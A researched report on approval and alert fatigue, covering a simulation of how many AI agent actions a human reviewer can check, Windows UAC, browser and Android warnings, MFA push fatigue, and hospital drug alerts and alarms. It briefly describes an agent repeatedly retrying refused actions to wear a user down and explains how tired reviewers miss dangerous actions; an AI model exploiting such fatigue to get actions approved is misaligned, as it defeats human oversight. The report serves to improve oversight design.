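If the cause is information missing from the prompt, people will overlook dangerous actions as often at the first prompt as at the three-hundredth, and rest will make no difference. They may also stop reading carefully once they learn that it rarely helps, which would look like fatigue in a company's records even though the prompt caused it. A better prompt would state what the command will affect, such as how many files it will delete, who else uses them and whether anyone can restore them. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same actions, one with those facts and one without.

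### Skimming can be a reasonable use of time

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that users often behave rationally when they reject security advice. The advice protects them from an occasional loss but requires effort every day, and that effort can be a greater burden than the loss.

His argument carries over to approval prompts. For the person at the keyboard, careful reading is worthwhile when:

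chance of danger × extra chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's time is worth $60 an hour and reading a prompt takes 30 seconds, which costs 50 cents. One prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and reading raises the chance of catching it from zero to 60%. Reading then pays only if the average dangerous action would cost the developer more than about $830. A broken test folder would cost less than that. A leaked customer database would cost vastly more, but most of that loss would fall on the company and its customers. Skimming can therefore be sensible for the developer even when it is bad for everyone else.

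Research on rare targets gives some support to this view. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as probably adaptive in most circumstances, though perhaps not in medical screening.

People who skim because careful reading seems to take more time than the risk justifies should slow down when a prompt clearly involves high stakes. Someone who approves a production change as quickly as a test run probably isn't weighing time against risk, unless the prompt doesn't show the difference. Reminders to be careful don't change this tradeoff, but a company could change it by removing low-value prompts, making the rest faster to judge, or giving reviewers paid time to read them.

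### How more prompts can mean less safety

Extra prompts do harm if each one makes the reviewer less reliable on those that follow. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates this with a guard, a program that gives every proposed action a risk score. The guard sends actions above a chosen score to a human reviewer and allows the rest. The reviewer's reliability is the chance that they stop a dangerous action:

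r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, so it falls to 60% at review 45. It reaches its minimum of 20% at review 65 and stays there.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard allowed it or because the reviewer missed it. Sending more actions to the reviewer reduces the guard's misses but increases the reviewer's. The simulation found the share that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

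| Reviewer's capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if everything goes to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For C = 25, the best policy sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer. Of the 83 dangerous actions in the set, about 35 got through under that policy, compared with about 47 when the reviewer saw everything.

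Suppose a fresh reviewer faces a queue long enough to exhaust them, so that their reliability falls from 100% to 20% by the end. Adding one action at the front pushes every later action back by one place. Together, these shifts reduce the expected number of dangerous actions caught by 0.8 times the average chance that a later action is dangerous. Reviewing the added action increases that number by the chance that it is dangerous. The extra review therefore helps only if the added action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the average action behind it. This threshold is the same whether danger is common or rare, but applying it requires a guard that can identify the less risky actions. The guard in the simulation was poor at this, and to send every dangerous action to review it had to send almost every safe one as well.

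The simulation shows that more oversight could reduce safety, but not that it does so with real people. Its fatigue curve, including the capacity, slope and 20% minimum, is an assumption and was not fitted to human reviewers. The curve optimistically starts from a perfect reviewer and includes no recovery after a break.

The 125 actions are also a small and unusual set. One author labelled them all and deliberately chose many hard cases. About two-thirds are labelled dangerous, partly because the label includes actions that merely deserve approval, so the set can't be used to measure how people perform when danger is rare. The labels are also open to dispute. Three AI personas acting as reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, agreed only moderately about the risks, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect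 agreement. People might disagree more or less than these personas did.

The result also depends on reviewers becoming less reliable as they review more actions. A reviewer might instead catch 60% of dangerous actions however many they have already reviewed, perhaps because the prompts leave out the information needed to catch the other 40%. Each dangerous action that skipped review would then lose a 60% chance of being caught, so sending every action to that reviewer would let the fewest dangerous ones through.

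## How did people respond to earlier permission prompts and security warnings?

Long before AI agents existed, people had to approve risky actions in Windows, web browsers, phone apps and login systems. As with an agent, the user's click allowed the action to go ahead. The makers of these products responded to careless clicking in different ways, and some published the results.

### User Account Control in Windows

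Windows Vista introduced User Account Control (UAC) in 2007. When a program requested administrator rights, which allow changes to the whole computer, the screen dimmed and the user had to approve or cancel. Three-quarters of machines had only one account, with full administrator rights, so in earlier versions of Windows any program on them could change the system without the owner knowing.

In October 2008, Microsoft vice president Ben Fathi published data on Windows Vista's permission prompts in *User Account Control*, using data from customers who had agreed to share it. In Vista's first months, prompts appeared in half of all sessions (a session ended at logoff or after 24 hours). After the first major update, they appeared in a third. Home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of prompts at first and 91% after the update. Fathi worried that they were clicking out of habit. High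 approval rates alone can't prove that, but in a lab study only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some didn't remember seeing one.

The prompts had more effect on software developers. By August 2008 the number of applications and tasks that triggered them had fallen from 775,312 to 168,149, largely because developers had rewritten programs to work without administrator rights. This made users safer as well as less annoyed, because the rewritten programs no longer had the power to change the system.

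Windows 7, released in 2009, also cut prompts in a riskier way, by letting many programs that came with Windows gain administrator rights without a prompt. The new default, one of four settings described in Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)*, prompted users when other programs tried to change the computer, but not when users changed Windows settings themselves.

Before choosing this default for the test version, Microsoft tried the old and new settings on two groups of ordinary users. People found the prompts irritating once they saw more than two in a session. Jon DeVaan reports in *Update on UAC* that more than two prompts appeared in 1 session in 6.7 under the Vista setting and 1 in 24 under the new one. Microsoft also counted the people whose machines had needed its Defender software to remove malware, and found no meaningful difference between the groups.

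Few companies check for harm before they cut prompts, so this trial deserves some credit. But DeVaan didn't give the number of participants or the infection rates, and a small trial could easily miss a real difference. If, for example, 0.5% of machines picked up malware under the old setting and 1% under the new one, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

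### What security researchers said Windows 7 gave up

Rafael Rivera and Long Zheng showed in early 2009 that a script could switch off UAC in the test version of Windows 7 without triggering a prompt, as Redmond Channel Partner reported in *Microsoft Plans To Fix UAC Security in Windows 7 RC* (2009). Microsoft first replied that the system was working as designed, because the malicious script would already have to be on the machine. Within days, however, two executives promised in Microsoft's *UAC Feedback and Follow-Up* that any change to the UAC level would need confirmation, just as people must enter an old password to set a new one.

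A more serious objection was that malware could use the trusted Windows programs to gain administrator rights silently. In *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, Mark Russinovich conceded this on Microsoft's behalf, but he argued that malware could also hijack requests that users approved, so the new default was no less secure than the old one. Microsoft refused to let users add their own programs to the list of programs exempt from prompts, a feature that would have worked much like an agent's allow rules. Russinovich explained that Microsoft feared developers would have their installers add programs to the list instead of fixing them.

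In November 2009 Chester Wisniewski of Sophos, an antivirus company, tried ten pieces of malware on Windows 7 with the default setting and no antivirus software. Seven ran without a prompt, one triggered a prompt and two didn't work, according to *Windows 7 UAC Is Ineffective Security Solution for Malware, Sophos Says* (Prince, 2009). Wisniewski concluded that Microsoft had cut too many prompts. But the test, as Prince describes it, did not include the Vista setting, so it can't show how much protection the change removed. Russinovich had already pointed out that malware can steal or delete a user's files without administrator rights, which would not trigger a prompt under either setting.

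Microsoft's security staff later agreed with the critics. A member of one of its security teams, writing as spoofy in *Evolving the Windows User Model* (2025), said that silent elevation had "introduced a huge hole in the Windows security model". A new feature, Administrator protection, removes nearly all silent elevation, so people who turn it on will see more prompts than before. They will still see far fewer than in Vista, because Microsoft has removed many needless requests for administrator rights.

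The reversal is still incomplete. Microsoft withdrew administrator protection after finding a reliability problem, according to a January 2026 note in Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025). It began rolling the feature out again in August 2026, off by default, according to *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026).

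### Warnings in web browsers

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, studied more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users saw during ordinary browsing. The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed to continue to the site. If people ignored every warning, this rate would be similarly high for all kinds.

| Type of warning | Firefox click-through rate | Chrome click-through rate |
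|---|---|---|
| Malware: the site may infect the computer | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing: the site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL: the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the right site | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, nearly all of which were correct. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of SSL warnings, but that is not the share of attacks they missed. SSL warnings were much less reliable, because a badly configured website could trigger one when there was no attack.

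The large gap between the browsers' click-through rates for SSL warnings arose partly because Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site by default, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times. For the same behaviour, Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%) and Chrome nine from ten (90%). Allow rules could similarly distort an agent's approval rate by removing prompts that the user would always have approved.

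Extra clicks probably don't explain the gap between Firefox's and Chrome's click-through rates for SSL warnings. Firefox users had to click three times to get past a warning and Chrome users only once, but 84% of Firefox users who made the first two clicks also made the third. For malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required more clicks than Firefox and still had higher click-through rates.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through about half of the warnings for the most common SSL error within 1.7 seconds. For expired certificates, a rarer error, they took 2.7 seconds to click through the same share. Users may also have clicked faster on the common error because they had learned that it was usually harmless.

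Later research suggests that habit is only part of the explanation. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. According to the study's abstract, on Google's page for Adrienne Porter Felt, people's reasons for their responses varied with context, and no single failure, such as habituation, dominated.

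Technical skill did not reliably make people more cautious. Linux users on Firefox dismissed 34.8% of phishing warnings, while Windows users dismissed 8.9%, although Linux gives no extra protection against phishing. The difference was not consistent across all warnings, but it gives reason to doubt that software developers will read an agent's prompts more carefully than other people.

### Redesigning a warning without making it clearer

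Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. The new version had simpler text and a bright blue button to go back to safety, and it hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested it in 2014 on people using early versions of Chrome and reported the results in *Improving SSL Warnings*. The share of warnings people heeded rose from 30.9% to 58.3%. The new text in the old design raised it only to 32.1%, so most of the increase came from the visual design.

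After Google released the new warning to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty probably wasn't the main cause of the increase.

People still didn't understand the warning much better. When a survey asked what might happen if they ignored it and offered two answers, 49.2% chose the right one, about the same as guessing. Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings in the field were about real attacks, so they knew that more people were turning back, but not how many had avoided an attack and how many had given up on a safe site.

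Pushing people towards the safe choice makes sense when they lose little by turning back. But an agent's approval prompts are mostly for harmless actions that the user wants to go ahead, so a large blue "No" button would mainly stop useful work.

Google has since tried to limit how often people see warnings. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that from October 2026 Chrome would warn people before their first visit to a public site without an encrypted connection. In 2015, when only 30–45% of page loads were encrypted, people would have seen this warning constantly. By about 2020 the share had reached 95–99%. Chrome also avoids repeating the warning for sites that someone visits regularly. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week.

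### Android permissions

Before a user installed an app, early versions of Android listed everything the app could access. The user could accept the whole list or do without the app. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17% paid attention to permissions during installation. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

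In 2015, Android 6.0 moved requests for sensitive permissions, such as access to the microphone or location, to the moment an app needed them. People could now refuse one permission and keep the app. The timing also made requests easier to judge, since a request for the microphone might appear just after someone pressed a button to record a voice message.

Bonné and colleagues followed 157 people using the new system for six weeks in 2017. They accepted 84% of requests, and one of their main reasons for accepting or refusing was whether they expected the app to need that permission. This suggests that many of them were judging the requests. The study doesn't show how much the new system improved on the old one, because the 2012 studies measured attention and understanding, not decisions about individual requests.

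Asking only at first use also meant that one approval could cover later uses the person might not have wanted. Someone who let an app use their location to find a nearby shop could also have been allowing it to use their location for advertising. An allow rule for an agent has the same weakness if a command is safe in one folder but dangerous in another.

### Login approvals on phones

Many companies require employees to approve each login on their phone after entering a password. In September 2022, an attacker who had obtained an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. According to Uber, the contractor eventually accepted one, and the attacker got in.

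Repetition makes even a small error rate dangerous. If a person had a 1% chance of wrongly approving any one request, independently of the others, the chance of at least one approval in 50 requests would be:

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = about 39%

The real chance could be higher if people approve a request just to make the notifications stop. An agent that kept retrying an action its user had refused could cause the same problem.

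Number matching makes a reflexive approval much harder. The login screen displays a number, and the user must type it into the app on their phone. Someone who didn't start the login can't see the number, so they have nothing to type. Microsoft made this compulsory for login requests in its Authenticator app in 2023. An attacker can still trick someone into entering the number, for instance by phoning and pretending to be technical support.

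Typing a number would help less when people approve an agent's actions. It works for logins because the user only needs to know whether they are the person logging in, and the number on the screen is good evidence of that. A developer reviewing an agent's request to delete a database already knows that the agent is theirs, so copying a code would slow them down without telling them whether the deletion is safe. Typing the database's name might be better, because they would at least have to notice which database the agent was going to delete.

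### Why a trial can miss the harm from fewer prompts

Microsoft's trial for Windows 7 compared malware infections under the old and new settings, while the browser and Android studies measured what people noticed, understood or chose. Infections are a more direct measure of harm, but even a larger trial might have missed the weakness that Microsoft's security staff later described. Hardly anyone was using Windows 7 yet, so attackers had little reason to write malware that exploited silent elevation. After the release, they could try it on millions of machines, and ways around UAC multiplied. A trial of an agent setting with fewer prompts could likewise look safe if it ended before attackers had adapted.

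## What has alert fatigue done in hospitals?

Microsoft and Google could count how many people clicked through a warning, but they could rarely tell whether a click had hurt anyone. Hospitals have a better chance of finding out, because they record what each patient received and what happened next. Much of their experience with alert fatigue comes from alerts that appear when doctors order drugs and from alarms on bedside monitors.

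### How drug alerts and monitor alarms work

When a doctor orders a drug on a computer, software checks the order against the patient's record and a database of rules. It raises an alert if, for example, the dose looks too high, the drug could interact badly with another one the patient takes, or the record lists an allergy. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes the allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama. An alert appears if the patient has a recorded allergy to the drug itself, to another drug of the same class, or to one from a wider group that might cause a similar reaction. The order is paused until the doctor accepts the alert or overrides it, which means going ahead with the order anyway, usually after choosing a reason from a list.

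A bedside monitor tracks measurements such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a technical fault such as a failed sensor interferes with monitoring. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that the most urgent alarms keep sounding until someone silences them, and that a patient can set one off by brushing their teeth.

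An alarm interrupts a nurse who may be with another patient. Unlike a drug alert, it doesn't make anything wait for an answer, and the patient who set it off can get worse while nobody responds.

### Why they go off so often

Manufacturers deliberately set monitor alarms to a low specificity, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. In other words, they accept many false alarms in order to miss few emergencies. Hospitals can change the settings, but they don't always make the monitors quieter. Drew and colleagues listed the defaults in the intensive care units of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where the hospital had made some alarms more noticeable and others less so:

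| Event | Manufacturer's default | Hospital's default |
|---|---|---|
| Three-second pause between heartbeats | Silent message | Two beeps |
| Breathing rate outside limits | Silent message | Two beeps |
| Atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm | Silent message | One beep |
| Fast heart rate | Two beeps above 150 a minute | Two beeps above 130 a minute |
| Short run of fast beats from the heart's lower chambers | Three beeps, repeated continually | One beep |

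Drug alerts cover too many cases for a different reason. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that the companies that supply lists of drug interactions don't have each patient's details, so they rate an interaction for a generic case. Allergy records add to the problem because they mix true allergies with side effects. Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, found that 38% of the reactions behind opioid allergy alerts at two Boston hospitals were probably side effects such as an upset stomach. In preliminary interviews, hospital staff said they were reluctant to correct these records because they saw that as the job of the patient's regular doctor.

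Avoiding blame is another reason for makers and hospitals to keep alerts. If a hospital removes an alert and a patient then suffers the harm it warned about, lawyers can point to the missing alert. If the alert appeared and a doctor overrode it, the doctor has to explain why. The time that staff lose to false alarms rarely leads to a lawsuit. The primer *Alert Fatigue* lists the legal consequences of removing alerts as an obstacle to reducing them. After a 17-year-old died following a routine tonsillectomy in 2012, a malpractice case over allegations that alarms had not alerted staff ended in a $6 million settlement, according to Relias Media's *Teen’s death, $6 million settlement put the spotlight on alarm fatigue*.

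### How often doctors override alerts, and how often they are right

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Doctors overrode an average of 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then checked many of these overrides against patients' charts and published guidelines, and judged 29.4% to 100% of them appropriate.

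An override rate, like an approval rate, is on its own a poor measure of how careful people were. In one of the reviewed studies, of outpatient care, doctors overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. About 6% of all the allergy alerts therefore ended in an inappropriate override, compared with about 69% of the kidney alerts.

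Many alerts are also irrelevant. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one alert in eleven justified any action before the patient's next regular visit, so a doctor who judged every alert correctly would still dismiss 91% of them. Even alerts with the highest severity rating can be mostly unhelpful. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

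Whether an override is appropriate is a matter of judgement, however. In two studies of intensive care units that Poly and colleagues examined, reviewers rated 0% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate in one and 84% in the other. Doctors in the two places may have behaved differently, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same criteria, but those criteria could still have been wrong.

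A more revealing test is whether doctors respond differently when the danger is greater. The results are worrying:

- At the Boston hospitals, doctors overrode 87.8% of opioid alerts for potentially life-threatening reactions and 89% of the others. They did pay attention to how closely the drug matched the allergy, overriding roughly three-quarters of alerts for exact matches and over 90% of those for related drugs.
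- At the Alabama hospital in 2023, doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 allergy alerts. The rate was 98.5% when the recorded reaction was life-threatening, and 98.7% when the drug matched the allergy exactly.

The Alabama figures suggest that doctors overrode alerts by reflex, and doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often saw the alerts coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. But 70% of the alerts were for drugs that the patient had already received, in most cases after someone had recorded the allergy. Overriding those alerts might well have been right, whether or not the doctor read them. The risk is that the same reflex would also dismiss an alert for a patient who had never taken the drug, and doctors overrode 98.8% of those alerts.

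The stated reasons don't show how much thought went into an override. The most common one in Alabama was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which someone could give as easily in a hurry as after careful thought. In Boston, doctors gave no reason for 44.9% of their opioid overrides.

Override rates have also risen. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors at two large academic medical centres overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, but so could a change in the mix of alerts. Opioid alerts at the Boston hospitals rose from 10,500 in 2004 to 55,048 in 2013, and doctors overrode them more often than allergy alerts in general. A larger share of opioid alerts would raise the overall rate even if no doctor's habits changed.

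### Workload or repetition?

Clinicians may respond to fewer alerts because they are tired or busy, in which case lighter schedules should help, or because of the alerts themselves, in which case hospitals need to change the alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The study covered primary care rather than hospitals, and most of its useful results concern reminders, such as a prompt to offer a vaccine.

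Clinicians who saw more patients or had more appointments were no less likely to accept reminders. But the likelihood of accepting any given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders when receiving three per visit would be expected to accept 14% when receiving four. Acceptance also dropped by 10% for each increase of 5 percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year.

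Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians became habituated to newly introduced reminders and gradually responded to them less, but found no evidence of this. The test covered only six reminders and 46 clinicians, so it could have missed a modest decline. They cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

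Drug alerts were harder to study because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%, about four times the share that doctors accepted.

These are associations, and clinicians whose patients trigger many reminders may differ in other ways. Part of the repetition effect may also not be fatigue, since a clinician who declined a reminder in March for a good reason will probably decline it again in June. Even so, the results support removing repeated alerts more than they support blaming long patient lists.

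Research published in 2026 adds detail, though much of it relies on self-reports by staff. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for another reason. One participant said they felt no fatigue because the alerts were so poor that staff had stopped relying on them. A review, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10.

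### Harm from missed alarms

Nurses in intensive care hear alarms throughout their shifts. In March 2013, Drew and colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the monitors of 461 patients at UCSF. Most were silent messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Trained nurses then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to treat. The study did not measure how staff responded to the alarms or whether patients were harmed.

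The clearest figures on harm come from incidents reported to the Joint Commission, a US accreditation body. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) counts 98 alarm-related events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in extra care or a longer stay. Alarm fatigue was the most common contributing factor. In 36 events, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off, which is the closest hospital equivalent to running an AI agent in bypass mode.

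The deaths that the Joint Commission describes include that of a 60-year-old man with a head injury in 2010. Alarms signalled that his heart rate was climbing and his blood oxygen was falling, but staff did not respond for an hour, until a critical alarm showed he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage.

Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the Joint Commission sees only a small proportion of them and warns against using its numbers to draw conclusions about frequency or trends. A separate US Food and Drug Administration database had 566 reports of alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, and experts consider that an undercount as well. Neither total shows how many patients the alarms saved.

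*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Staff in some hospitals disabled or avoided the alarms because they were exhausted by earlier experience.

### Harm from overridden drug alerts

Few studies of drug alerts follow patients far enough to detect harm. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, only five looked at adverse drug events (injuries caused by a drug), and all five linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events. Légat and colleagues found only one study that specifically measured outcomes of allergy alerts, in which overrides seldom led to harm. The findings are compatible because an inappropriate override can raise a patient's risk several times over even when most patients come to no harm.

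An 86-year-old woman died after receiving ten times the correct dose of digoxin, a heart drug, for four days. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) concludes that even conscientious staff may wrongly override warnings when they have to work through a lot of information.

The benefit of the alerts when they work as intended is also uncertain. According to a US government summary of *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and Slight, 2018), drug alerts may reduce errors but "have yet to improve clinical outcomes".

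### A 39-fold overdose, person by person

The best-known case is a 2013 overdose at UCSF. Pablo Garcia, aged 16, was in hospital for a routine colonoscopy and was supposed to take one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic. He received 38½ tablets, which most accounts round to 39, after several people and machines had handled the order.

1. The doctor, Lucca, first ordered the drug by body weight, as hospital policy required. A second policy meant that the pharmacist, Chan, needed her to enter it again as a number of milligrams, so he sent her a text message. She reopened the order, typed "160" and clicked "Accept", according to an extract from Wachter's account on the blog Isegoria. She meant 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But the dose box was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the system multiplied 160 by Garcia's weight. For 38½ tablets, that weight must have been about 38.5 kilograms: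 160 × 38.5 = 6,160 milligrams.
2. The system showed Lucca an overdose alert, and she clicked out of it, as Wachter recounts in EyeWorld, a magazine for eye surgeons. Another doctor told the magazine that he might see similar alerts five to ten times a day and usually clicked them away.
3. Chan had to approve every drug order for the children's wards before it could reach a nurse, according to O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book. The number was the one he had asked for, and he approved it. Wachter's explanation, in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), is that the people checking saw the right number and missed the wrong unit.
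4. A robot collected the tablets and put them on plastic rings. Technicians sorted the robot's packages by destination only, because the hospital had dropped the step in which a pharmacist checked them, as Chan told Wachter in a passage that the blog Rough Type quotes.
5. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose looked large. She considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Then she scanned the barcode, which confirmed the dose, and wondered whether Garcia might be in a research programme. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) describes her unwrapping the pills, which filled half a cup.
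6. Garcia swallowed them all. He later had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

Alert fatigue can explain the second step, but not the whole chain. The barcode scan compared the pills with the order, so it could only confirm that the robot had packed what the doctor ordered. Levitt had noticed the one fact that mattered, and the scan gave her a reason to set it aside, which is closer to over-reliance on automation than to fatigue.

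The case also shows how extra checks can weaken each other. Suppose four people each miss 10% of errors. One error in 10,000 gets past all four if their misses are independent, but one in ten gets through if the last three trust the first. The pharmacist, the technicians and the nurse all had some reason to believe someone before them had checked the dose.

### What happened when hospitals cut or redesigned alerts

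Ranking alerts by severity, known as tiering, is one of the most common recommendations. In a 2009 study, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals whose ordering systems both checked for drug interactions. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* reports that doctors in the study accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked them, compared with 34% at the hospital that did not. The two hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the 100% rate suggests that doctors may have had little choice about accepting. The figures also don't show whether fewer patients came to harm.

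Boston Medical Center reduced monitor alarms in a trial on a heart unit where they had sounded more than 12,500 times a day for 28 patients, or about 450 times per patient. Staff identified the clinically significant alarms and silenced the rest, and the hospital required a response to every significant alarm. Audible alarms fell by 89%, to about 50 per patient per day. The share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%.

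*Sorting Sounds* (America's Essential Hospitals, 2014), an article about an award the project won, adds that no incident reports involving cardiac alarms followed. This is weak evidence on patient safety. The article gives no number of incidents before the project, and a unit with 28 patients may go some time without one by chance. Incident reports also depend on somebody noticing that an alarm should have sounded.

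St. Jude Children's Research Hospital removed unnecessary drug alerts, added information to the most important ones and used patients' laboratory results to decide when an alert should appear. Overrides fell by 40%, according to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health site. Fewer alerts usually mean fewer overrides, even if nobody reads the remaining alerts more carefully, so the drop doesn't show that staff paid more attention. A programme in the US Veterans Affairs health system produced what *Alert Fatigue* calls a small but meaningful reduction in alerts. Both results measure the burden on staff rather than patient outcomes.

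Sometimes one badly written rule causes much of the burden. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one combination of blood thinners accounted for 49.8% of all "very severe" alerts. False alerts arose partly because the software checked for overlapping prescriptions over too long a period. Correcting a rule like that could remove many alerts without increasing risk.

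Masud and colleagues suggest a broader rule that would suppress allergy alerts for drugs a patient has already received. They estimate that hospitals could remove 52% to 70% of allergy alerts this way. They haven't tested the rule on patients, and they point out that if doctors override alerts automatically, a record that a patient received a drug doesn't show that anyone judged it safe. A safer version would also check for evidence that the patient had no reaction.

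Research on all these remedies remains limited. The 2026 review of alerts and nursing vigilance found that ranking alerts, requiring reasons for overrides and using machine learning to suppress alerts had each proved feasible only in single-site studies.

### A stop that doctors could hardly override

Brian Strom and colleagues tested the opposite approach, making one important alert much harder to dismiss. The alert warned doctors against combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with the antibiotic that Garcia received, because the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. Strom called this one of the very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter".

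In 2006 and 2007, the researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals in Philadelphia to one of two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist intervened, as usual. In the other group, the computer blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

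The stop worked far better by that measure. Clinicians responded in the intended way to 57.2% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. But the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

Accounts differ on whether the delays harmed patients. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four patients was harmed. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people".

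If clinicians in the stop group had responded like those in the control group, they would have dropped the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts instead of 111. By this rough calculation, the stop changed about 85 orders, and it delayed four treatments. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, and how badly. We can't tell from the trial, because its main measure was prescribing, not bleeding.

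The review board had at first rejected the study because its members thought the stop would so obviously work that it would be unethical to leave some patients with the usual safeguard. They were right about its effect on prescribing, but only monitoring patients revealed the delays.

### What carries over to AI agents

Companies that use agents could copy the more revealing test of hospital alerts by comparing how often people approve dangerous and harmless commands. If the two rates are similar, people are probably not reading the commands, whatever the overall approval rate. Logs alone are not enough for this test, because someone has to decide afterwards which commands were dangerous, as pharmacists did with patients' charts.

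The evidence on repeated alerts also seems relevant to AI agents. An agent that asks ten times to run the same test resembles a hospital system that keeps warning about a drug the patient has taken for years. Suppressing the repeats makes sense in both cases. But a drug usually affects the same patient in much the same way, so a good history is stronger evidence for a drug than for a command, which can be safe in one folder and dangerous in another.

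Hospital results are also a doubtful guide to how well people review an AI agent's actions. Doctors and nurses have years of training in the decisions that alerts concern, and they often know the patient. People who approve an agent's actions may lack comparable training and familiarity with the task, particularly if they use an agent because they can't do the work themselves. They might therefore catch fewer errors than clinicians do, even when they read every prompt.

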